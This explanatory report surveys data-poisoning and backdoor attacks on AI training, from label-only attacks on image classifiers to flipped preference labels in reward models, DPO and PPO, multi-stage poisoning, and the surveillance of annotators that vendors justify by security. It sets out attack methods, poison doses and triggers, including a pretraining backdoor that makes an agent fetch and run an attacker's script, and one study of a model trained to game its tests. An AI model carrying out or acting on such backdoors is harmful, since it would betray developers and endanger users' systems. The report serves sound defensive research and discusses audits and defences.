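Incorrect labels can do more than reduce a model's accuracy. In an ordinary backdoor attack on an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories), the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some training images and changes their labels. Annotators who only supply labels cannot alter the images, so they seemed unable to carry out this kind of attack.

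*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes FLIP, a method for planting a backdoor by changing only labels. The attacker first trains their own model on pictures that contain the trigger, saving its weights along the way. They then look for labels on the clean pictures that would move the weights in nearly the same direction. From the same saved weights, they take one training step with the triggered pictures and another with the clean pictures under the new labels. They divide the squared distance between the two results by the squared length of the step with the triggered pictures, and adjust the labels to reduce that ratio. Finally, they flip the labels of the pictures for which the adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong category.

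The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories. Flipping 1,000 labels (2%) produced an attack success rate of 99.4% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 1.8%. The trained model labeled a truck with the trigger as a deer, although none of its training pictures contained the trigger.

FLIP requires particular labels on particular pictures, so its success depends heavily on how the vendor assigns work. If each picture's label were decided by a majority vote of three annotators, attackers who could choose which pictures they labeled could flip the 1,000 they wanted with 2,000 votes, 1.3% of the total. If the vendor assigned pictures at random, a hostile 5% of annotators would win the vote on only about seven of those 1,000.

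Later work has tried to find the flipped labels before training. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack with 1,500 flips and tested audits that flag a picture if its label does not fit its appearance. Older defences judged appearance with a model trained on the suspect labels, so the model had already learned to group the mislabelled pictures with their false category. In the dog-to-cat version of the attack, one such check ranked a flipped label as more suspicious than a correct one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on the labels, the same check ranked them correctly 97% of the time.

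Dey and Islam's best audit compares each picture with the average of its category, deletes the misfits and trains a new model on the rest. For trucks labelled as deer, it deleted 6% of the pictures and cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's inventors had recommended, deleted 20% of the pictures and cut the rate to 1%. Dogs labelled as cats were harder to catch, because they can more easily pass for honest mistakes. The audit cut that attack's success rate from 95% to 24%, but even a model trained on correct labels mistakes 6% of triggered dogs for cats.

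An attacker who knows about the audit can choose flips that it will miss. On the dog and cat pictures, the best audit found only 1.4% of these flips, while a cruder one that counts disagreeing neighbours found 58.5% of them. Evading the audits also weakened the attack. It succeeded on only 14 to 24% of triggered pictures after the audits' deletions, and its success rate was four or five percentage points higher without the audits.

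These experiments involved classifiers with fixed categories, and language models trained on preference data need separate tests.

### Expert review

Neither gold questions nor voting works well for the pharmacist's main task, writing answers from scratch. Nobody has a correct answer in advance to compare with hers, and three pharmacists would write three different good answers. The vendor has to pay another expert to read her work, and usually cannot afford a close check of every line.

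Checking a sample can still work if the fault is obvious. Suppose an annotator has planted 90 harmful answers in a batch, as in the backdoor experiment that Sanderson and colleagues ran on language models. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of the batch has a 99% chance of seeing at least one of them. A detailed answer to a dangerous request should stand out if the guidelines call for a refusal. But if the 90 answers recommend one company's painkiller to people who work nights, the reviewer will see four or five reasonable recommendations and may never connect them.

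Chatbots make review harder because they write fluent text in seconds, and a tired reviewer may mistake fluency for expertise. According to Landymore, people working on Scale's Google programme submitted so much chatbot text that managers advised supervisors to use ZeroGPT, a tool that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a passage. If an annotator hired for their judgement as a pharmacist submits a chatbot's answers instead, the developer may train its model on the chatbot's mistakes. The annotator may also have pasted confidential guidelines into a competitor's product.

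Detection has victims of its own when it goes wrong, such as the contractors whom Scale banned by mistake.

### What monitoring costs annotators

Vendors have a security reason to monitor annotators as they work. Repeated face checks make it harder to rent out an account, because the owner has to be available for each check. Screen recordings can reveal a chatbot in another window. Neither is foolproof, since the owner can cooperate with the renter and an annotator can consult a chatbot on a phone.

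*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Outlier's August 2026 notice about screen monitoring. The monitoring tool captures the screen about once a minute on some projects and can also record video. The captures may include private messages and other tabs. Scale deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and may keep video for 90 days. In severe cases, a single capture flagged by software can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay.

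On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, each concerning an individual Outlier worker. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that two went to Austria and one each to regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead.

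noyb's five complaints against Scale AI concern advertising and analytics trackers on its Outlier work platform, repeated face and ID checks by the verification firm Persona, and Scale's alleged failure to answer workers' requests for their own data. Researchers found up to 19 trackers, some of which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). They said the recorded data could be turned into a video of an entire work session. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* reports that the platform has more than 900,000 workers, though this does not show how many of them the practices affected.

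Scale called the claims unfounded and inaccurate. It said verification and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and ensure accurate pay. It also said that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that contributors switch on the screen recorder themselves. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo and Popular AI wrote about them.

Workers' consent does little to justify the screen recorder, because those who refuse it cannot do paid work on the projects that require it, although they can stay on Outlier and take others. According to its own notice, Scale relies on its "legitimate interests" under the GDPR, rather than consent, to use this tool. That legal basis requires weighing a business's needs against the rights of the people it monitors.

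The security argument is reasonably good for face checks and for screen captures that Scale deletes within a week. It is weaker for recordings that are kept for a long time, because they can leak, as contractors allege happened to screenshots at Mercor.

There is hardly any security argument for the advertising trackers. According to the complaints, trackers associated with TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook sent out identifiers and details of the pages workers were using. Meta, which owns Facebook, and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, both develop their own AI models. A lawyer for noyb asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Scale's other clients have reason to ask the same question. If the page details identify a project, the trackers could reveal to a competitor what those clients are training their models to do.

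## How corrupted preference labels change a model

A dishonest annotator can corrupt preference data just by marking the worse of two answers as the better one, which trains the model towards the answer that honest people would reject. A few hundred swapped labels hardly change a model's average behaviour, but if they are all on prompts that share a trigger, they can reverse its behaviour whenever the trigger appears.

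### How a reward model turns labels into scores

Suppose a chatbot has written two answers to a question about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. One warns of the interaction, and the other says there is no problem. The usual way to train a reward model to score them relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts a difference in scores into a probability:

P(the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

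Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that the choices the annotators made become as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the loss

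L = −Σ ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where the sum runs over all pairs in the preference data, y⁺ is the answer with the mark and y⁻ is the other one. A pair adds little to the loss if y⁺ already scores well above y⁻, and a lot if the scores are in the wrong order. An honest mark and a dishonest one enter the formula in the same way.

### The arithmetic of flipped labels

Let p be the probability that an honest annotator prefers the safe answer, and suppose an attacker flips a fraction f of the labels on triggered prompts. The safe answer ends up with the mark if an honest annotator chose it and the attacker left the label alone, or if the annotator chose the unsafe answer and the attacker flipped the label. Its share of the marks is therefore

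q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

A reward model that fits these labels exactly has σ(gap) = q, where the gap is the safe answer's score minus the unsafe one's, so the gap is ln(q / (1 − q)). The table uses p = 0.9 and assumes that triggered prompts make up 1% of the dataset.

| Flipped share of triggered labels (f) | Flipped share of all labels | Safe answer's share of marks (q) | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
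| 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 0.26 | −1.05 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Flipping 0.8% of all labels is thus enough to give the unsafe answer a clear lead on triggered prompts.

This assumes that the reward model can distinguish triggered prompts from the rest and score them separately. If it could not, the same flips would be diluted across the whole dataset, and the gap would fall only from 2.20 to 2.13. Experiments are needed to determine how many examples a real model needs to learn this distinction.

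An attacker who invents a trigger and writes every prompt that contains it can flip all the labels on those prompts. If the attacker instead relies on a feature that honest prompts also contain, such as a mention of night shifts, the flipped labels have to outnumber the honest ones.

### From scores to a chatbot's behaviour

PPO has the reward model score the chatbot's own answers and adjusts the chatbot's weights to increase

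average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability before preference training began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot has moved from that starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

The chatbot that does best on this measure has a known form: π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO works backwards from this. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). Substituting that into the reward model's loss removes Z(x), which is the same for both answers, and leaves

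L_DPO = −Σ ln σ(β ln [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β ln [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

DPO can therefore train the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs. In theory both methods produce the same chatbot, so flipped labels should do the same damage with either.

Dividing by β can turn a small difference in score into a very large difference in behaviour. With β = 0.1, a gap of −1.05 multiplies the odds of the unsafe answer over the safe one by more than 30,000 compared with the starting chatbot. Real training stops well short of that theoretical ideal. Still, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues found in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) that lowering β made DPO models easier to poison, as the formula suggests.

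### The first attacks on preference data

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 gave attackers different powers and aims. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to make a chatbot answer any harmful request that contained a secret word. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a method called RankPoison to try to make answers longer, which costs customers money when they pay by length. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to plant mentions of companies, politicians or causes, as did Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) in *PoisonBench*.

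| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Poison fraction of the preference data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | 0.5% to 10% | 0.5% corrupted the reward model; the chatbot needed about 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels only | 5% | 73% of answers were longer than the clean model's, against 57% with randomly chosen flips |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | New pairs, including the answers | 1% to 5% | The attack worked in 18 of 24 cases |
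| Fu and colleagues | Prompts and preferred answers | 3% | Mentions rose by between 0.7 and 82 percentage points, depending on the model |

Rando and Tramèr found it much harder to corrupt the chatbot than the reward model. Their clean reward model, with 7 billion weights, ranked the safer answer first in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 212 training pairs (0.5%) lowered that to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Poisoning 5% lowered it to 28%, close to the 27% that a complete reversal would produce. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so an ordinary test would have missed the attack. The chatbots trained with PPO kept refusing triggered requests until 5% of the pairs were poisoned, though 3% was enough if PPO ran for twice as long or the attacker targeted a single harmful topic.

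Every triggered label in that experiment was flipped, so f was 1 throughout. The difference between 0.5% and 5% therefore reflects how many examples the models needed to learn the trigger, which the formula leaves out.

Wang and colleagues' attacker could not add a trigger or write anything, so the attack depended entirely on which labels were flipped. They listed the pairs in which the preferred answer was the shorter one, kept those to which a clean reward model gave similar scores, and flipped the pairs with the largest difference in length. Average answer length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% after random flips. The method left clear-cut safety judgements alone, so it did less of the damage that a developer would be likely to notice.

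The other two experiments mostly show that results vary. Baumgärtner and colleagues could make a model praise a target in nearly every answer, but found it harder to make a model criticise one. Fu and colleagues tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found that larger models were not reliably more resistant. In one family, planted mentions rose by 31 points in the 7-billion-weight model, 78 in the 14-billion one and 54 in the 32-billion one.

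### Why DPO proved easier to poison than PPO

Under PPO, a false label affects the chatbot only through the reward model's scores for answers the chatbot writes itself. If the chatbot hardly ever writes a harmful answer during training, the corrupted reward model has almost none to reward. Baumgärtner and colleagues saw this with a simpler method than PPO, in which the chatbot writes 32 answers and trains on the one with the highest score. The attack succeeded whenever the model mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers before that stage. DPO trains directly on the attacker's preferred answer, whether or not the chatbot would have written it.

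DPO also rewards careful selection. The strength with which each pair pushes on the chatbot's weights is proportional to

σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)), where r̂(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

This is close to 1 when the chatbot strongly favours the answer that the label rejects. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore trained a clean model first, then flipped the labels on the pairs where it favoured the correct answer most strongly. They asked GPT-4 to rate how harmful the poisoned model's answers were, from 1 to 5. Flipping 212 chosen pairs, 0.5% of the data, gave a rating of 3.4. With random flips, it took about 1,700 pairs, or 4%, to reach the same rating. Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar selection against their reward model and gained almost nothing.

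The often-quoted figures of 0.5% poisoned data for DPO and 4 or 5% for PPO thus compare an attack that selects which examples to poison with one that doesn't. With random flips, DPO needed about as much poisoned data as PPO. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison, using the same attack on both methods. On a model with 2 billion weights and 10% poisoned data, the attack succeeded on 76% of prompts with unseen triggers under DPO and 69% under PPO. DPO does seem more vulnerable, but not by a factor of ten.

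Choosing which pairs to flip also requires knowledge that few attackers have. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed the full dataset and a clean version of the model they were attacking. The best pairs to flip for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for two other models, so an attacker could not simply use a different model to find them. Without a trigger, the attack was far weaker, and flipping 25% of the data selectively had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random.

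Even under DPO, a model can learn the false preference without consistently acting on it. An experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the training procedure of Fu and colleagues. In 10% of the preference pairs, the prompt was related to AI and the preferred answer was hostile to AI. The poisoned models learned to assign a higher probability to such answers than to the alternatives, but their responses to new prompts only partly reflected this preference.

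### How few flips are enough in theory

Later work used proofs instead of trial and error. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied DPO for a simplified model that scores each answer as a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that flipping a label shifts the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, by an amount that doesn't depend on the current weights. Let d be the difference between the two answers' features, and h the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The honest label contributes −βd × σ(−h) to the gradient, and the flipped label contributes +βd × σ(h). Since σ(h) + σ(−h) = 1, the difference is always βd.

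Training stops where the gradient is zero. To make it stop at weights they choose, attackers must flip labels so that the resulting shifts cancel the gradient from the uncorrupted labels at those weights. If that gradient has length G and no feature vector is longer than 1, each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so the attack needs at least G/(2β) flips. Yang and colleagues also proved conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. A developer could in principle use these conditions to certify a dataset against such attacks, but only for this simplified kind of model.

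In small experiments, the researchers tested whether an algorithm could find a successful attack that they knew existed. They chose 7 labels out of 50, or 10 out of 401, calculated the effect of flipping them, and ran the algorithm, which often recovered the set. These results do not show that flipping ten labels would redirect a chatbot trained on 100,000 pairs.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied how many of an existing attack's label flips are unnecessary. In a reward model with n fixed features, the labels affect training only through n sums, one for each feature. If there are many more preference pairs than features, many different sets of labels produce the same sums, and the attacker can pick the set that needs the fewest flips. They proved upper and lower bounds on this minimum number of flips. The proofs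 assume that training finds the exact optimum and that the attacker can change a label by a fraction, which is possible only when several people label each pair and their labels are averaged.

They then applied the method to the 5% of labels that RankPoison flips and trained real models with DPO. The method cut the number of flips by 20 to 30% on a dataset of 160,800 pairs, by 8 to 13% on one of 73,907, and not at all on one of 3,820. Some of this reduction weakened the attack, with one model's answers becoming 27% longer instead of 55%. Even a 30% reduction on the largest dataset leaves about 5,600 labels to flip.

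### Triggers that generalise

Developers can easily delete a secret trigger word once they find it, and users will almost never type it by accident. Dutta and colleagues instead used tone as the trigger. They wanted the model to give harmful answers when a violent request expressed anger, however the user phrased it.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry sentences, used a language model to convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar ones. They added the most typical sentence from each group to violent prompts and flipped the labels. With 1% of the data poisoned and 100 such sentences, a model with 8 billion weights gave harmful answers to 72% of violent prompts containing angry sentences it had not seen in training. The rate on the same test was 48% with a single secret word and 62% with 100 randomly chosen angry sentences, so variety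 accounted for more of the gain than selection. The model also gave harmful answers to 24% of normal prompts, which suggests that it was not very safe even without the trigger.

These results are experimental. The paper's theoretical part is an informal proposition about why typical sentences should work well, and it does not guarantee any success rate. Fu and colleagues had also found that a backdoor could respond to triggers absent from the poisoned data. A broad trigger can help an attacker, but safety testers are also more likely to set it off by chance.

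### Who could control enough labels

Rando and Tramèr assumed that one annotator both writes a prompt and ranks the answers, that nobody checks the labels, and that PPO reuses the same prompts. The Anthropic dataset they used did have a single annotator per item. It contains about 42,500 pairs of the relevant kind, so 0.5% is 212 pairs and 5% is about 2,100. At five minutes per comparison, one person could produce 212 pairs in 18 hours and 2,100 in a little over four weeks of full-time work.

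In a dataset of a million pairs, 5% would take the same person two years. The attacker's workload therefore depends heavily on whether the attack needs a fixed share or a fixed number of pairs. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that an attacker who adds new pairs must add them in proportion to the dataset's size, but that proof also concerns simplified models.

An annotator who only ranks answers is in a weaker position. To reverse the preference on prompts about night shifts, they would need to flip more than half of the labels on those prompts. If the vendor assigns work at random, they label about the same share of those prompts as of the whole project, so a lone annotator on a large project could not flip enough of them.

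A vendor can corrupt many more labels. If it supplies a fifth of a developer's preference data, it can poison 5% of the total by corrupting a quarter of its deliveries. An honest vendor has strong commercial reasons not to do this, but an intruder who can edit its database does not, and can flip thousands of labels in seconds. The intruder may also see enough of the dataset to choose which labels to flip by response length, as RankPoison does. Choosing them as Pathmanathan and colleagues did would require access to the developer's model, so that attack is more plausible for someone inside the developer.

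### Defences in preference training

The cheapest defence is to have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, which Rando and Tramèr mention. Suppose 5% of annotators are hostile and the vendor assigns the ranking at random. A hostile annotator can still put a trigger in a prompt, but an honest colleague will usually rank the answers, so f falls from 1 to 0.05. In the worked example, the reward gap then changes from 2.20 in favour of the unsafe answer to 1.82 in favour of the safe one. Splitting the work does not protect against a vendor or intruder who controls both steps.

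Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest getting the data for supervised fine-tuning and for the reward model from different sources. When they used a clean reward model to rank a poisoned chatbot's answers, the reward model seldom picked answers with the planted message until those answers became the majority.

Developers can also change the loss. A robust loss assumes that some fraction ε of the labels is wrong and corrects for it. One version replaces each pair's loss with

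[(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label flipped] / (1 − 2ε)

If 0.8% of labels are wrong and the errors are scattered at random, setting ε to 0.008 raises the gap in the worked example from 2.13 back to 2.20. If the same errors all fall on triggered prompts, the correction slightly worsens the gap, from −1.05 to −1.07. This robust loss protects against careless labeling, but a targeted attack violates its assumption that errors are equally likely everywhere.

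Developers can try to filter out suspect pairs. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, to identify 32 features related to safety. They scored each pair by how much more strongly the preferred answer activated these features than the rejected one did. Flipping the labels on the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores lowered a small reward model's result on a safety test from 92.3 to 83.1, while flipping labels at random made little difference. Deleting the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores from the unflipped dataset raised the result to 94.2.

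Flipping a pair also reverses the sign of its score, so the pairs that did the most damage in this attack would move to the bottom of the ranking, where the filter deletes first. An attacker who expects the filter can flip pairs with middling scores instead, but this weakens the attack. The attack by Dutta and colleagues was harder to remove. They tested six existing defences against it at a 10% poisoning rate. Five left the success rate on unseen triggers above 70%, and the best, which merges the suspect model with others, reduced it from 76% to 53%.

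Honest disagreement limits how strict a filter can be. In the worked example, one honest label in ten favours the unsafe answer. A developer who deleted every such label to remove an attacker's 0.8% would throw away about 14 honest labels for each dishonest one.

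## Poisoned data from several suppliers across training stages

A developer may scrape pretraining text from the web, buy examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from one vendor and get preference data from another. If the SFT vendor's data contains a backdoor, the model then trains on many thousands of examples from suppliers uninvolved in the attack. This later training erases the backdoor almost completely in some experiments, but in others the backdoor survives every stage. Poisoning two stages can also succeed at doses that fail in either stage alone.

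### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Researchers used to state the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depended on that percentage or on the number of poisoned documents. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each document contained a passage of ordinary writing, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

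The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

When an attack needs a fixed number of documents, a larger dataset doesn't make it harder. It may even make it easier, since a developer who collects text from more websites gives the attacker more places to put the same 250 documents. If the attack instead needed a fixed 0.1% of the text, the attacker would have to plant about 7,000 documents of this length to poison the smallest model and 155,000 to poison the largest. Large models would then be safer, because few attackers could plant that many.

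Souly and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, if the total rises from 1,000 to 100,000, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The formula was fitted to a limited range of data, and the researchers warn that other formulas might fit as well.

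The number of poisoned examples required still varies widely between attacks. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), about 50 were enough to make a model answer "Sure" to requests containing the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to make a 4-billion-weight model misuse its software tools. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number also depends on training settings. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights.

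The 250-document result therefore applies to one simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's best. It also covers only planting a backdoor, because the pretrained models in the main experiment never went through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30% in the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it to close to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion weights.

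### Poison in both fine-tuning and preference data

In the experiment described earlier, Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor during SFT with 90 poisoned refusals (2% of 4,500), and clean preference training then almost erased it. They then poisoned the preference data as well, by adding the same trigger sentence to some prompts and swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

The researchers used an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. They trained each model with SFT, followed by DPO, PPO or, for the two 8-billion-weight models, DPO and then PPO. The preference data came from the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr had used. To measure the attack's success, the researchers asked each model 250 harmful questions, with and without the trigger, and inspected the answers. They also scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model,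 because checking only for compliance doesn't distinguish a vague offer of help from detailed instructions.

The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-weight model after SFT and DPO. The numbers of preference pairs are based on the assumption that the team used all roughly 42,500 pairs in that part of the dataset.

| Poisoned share of SFT refusals | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Attack success rate |
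|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% (180 examples) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (about 640 pairs) | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (about 850 pairs) | 100% |
| 2% (90 examples) | 0.5% (about 210 pairs) | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (22 examples) | 1% (about 425 pairs) | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues add 0.5% and 1% to get a total budget of 1.5%, and conclude that splitting this budget between stages works better than using it all on DPO. They add that a larger budget, 2% plus 0.5%, did worse. But these percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. The successful split used about 450 examples, while the supposedly larger budget used only about 300. The more useful finding is that 22 poisoned refusals reduced the number of preference pairs the attacker needed by at least 200. One annotator could write those refusals in under two weeks, at three hours each.

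The combination mattered more with PPO. Swapping the answers in 5% of the preference pairs, roughly 2,100, achieved almost nothing by itself, and neither did poisoning the refusals. Together they produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. The smallest model resisted even when the team poisoned 10% of the pairs. (One figure caption attributes the detailed grid of PPO results to this same model, so it is unclear which model the smallest successful doses apply to.)

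The likely reason is that, under PPO, a corrupted reward model can reinforce harmful answers only if the chatbot already writes them. Poisoned SFT trains the chatbot to write them when the trigger is present.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training merely "deactivates" the SFT backdoor, which later poisoning can reactivate. Their three-stage experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because when clean DPO came between poisoned SFT and poisoned PPO, the backdoor largely disappeared and the corrupted reward model could not bring it back. In the successful two-stage attacks, the preference data was poisoned from the start, so nothing had deactivated the backdoor. A backdoor planted during DPO did survive into poisoned PPO.

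### Why testing each supplier separately can mislead

A developer might certify two vendors separately, one selling SFT examples and the other preference data. It trains one test model on the first vendor's examples, followed by clean PPO, and another on clean SFT examples and the second vendor's preference data. It finds no harmful behaviour in either model, so both vendors pass. Yet a model trained on both vendors' data could obey any harmful request that contains the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", meaning that an attack on one stage looks negligible until someone combines it with an attack on another.

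Even when testing the full combination of datasets, the developer in this example would need to know the trigger to detect the backdoor. Such testing is therefore necessary but not enough.

The illusion is less of a threat when the attackers are unrelated. Sanderson and colleagues also used a different trigger for each stage in the Llama model, poisoning 1% of the refusals (45 examples) and 1% of the DPO pairs. The unpoisoned reward model gave the answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger, where lower scores generally mean more harmful answers. Using both triggers together had about the same effect as using the DPO trigger alone. With PPO, neither trigger had much effect.

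Two independent saboteurs would thus be unlikely to help each other unless they chose the same trigger. The danger comes from someone who can reach both datasets, such as an intruder who hacks two vendors or an annotator who works for both. A vendor that sells both kinds of data gives an attacker the same opportunity in one place, which supports Baumgärtner and colleagues' advice to use separate sources.

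Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. This copy never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. When they added 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and no others.

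Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the tendency to use German is

a × (the task is a list of numbers) + b × (the user is Michael)

In the poisoned data, both conditions always hold, so training can determine only the sum of a (the effect of the number task) and b (the effect of Michael asking). The model tends to put most of the weight on a, so a question from Michael about something else does little to trigger German. The clean lists contain number tasks without Michael and no German. Training on them pushes a towards zero, so b has to account for the German in the poisoned data.

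More training on poison alone did not have the same effect. Even 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time. The researchers saw the same pattern in a more worrying setting, where the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests under a special instruction. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

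A developer who tests a vendor's batch by training a model on that batch alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the batch is combined with the rest of the training data, even if the rest is clean. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones in task and format, as they probably would if two vendors worked from the same guidelines.

### Backdoors that survive later training

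Clean training in later stages does not always remove the effects of earlier poisoning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then trained them with SFT and DPO on clean data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its private instructions, and the third gave it false beliefs or a preference for certain products without any trigger.

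The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. That is about a million tokens, not far above the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. The attack meant to make the model obey harmful requests did not survive. After clean training, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than unpoisoned ones, although the trigger often made them incoherent.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a pretraining dataset. Earlier researchers estimated that someone who timed their edits well could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before a public snapshot. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used, so such an attacker could poison about 0.27% of it.

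Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor, which would make an AI agent with command-line access download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could change the script at any time, and so use the same backdoor to steal files or delete them. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, again on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poisoned. The models then went through clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

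The most effective trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could appear naturally on a computer at Anthropic, so the attacker wouldn't have to put it there. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the malicious command in 50.9% of attempts. The paper's headline figure of 92.7% is the share of prompts on which the agent did so at least once in 32 attempts. That share was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without a trigger, the models hardly ever produced the command.

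A trigger made of rare characters worked much less well. With the largest model, it succeeded in only 1.8% of attempts, and 10.5% of prompts had at least one success in 32 attempts. If every prompt had been equally susceptible, about 44% would have had at least one success. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in a small share of the prompts.

These attacks also needed far more poison than the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. At 0.1%, the main design used about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 250, none of the agents that Hu and colleagues tried, whatever their size, produced the command. With 2,500, the largest agent produced it on 1.4% of prompts over 32 attempts, using the rare-character trigger, but this result came from a single training run.

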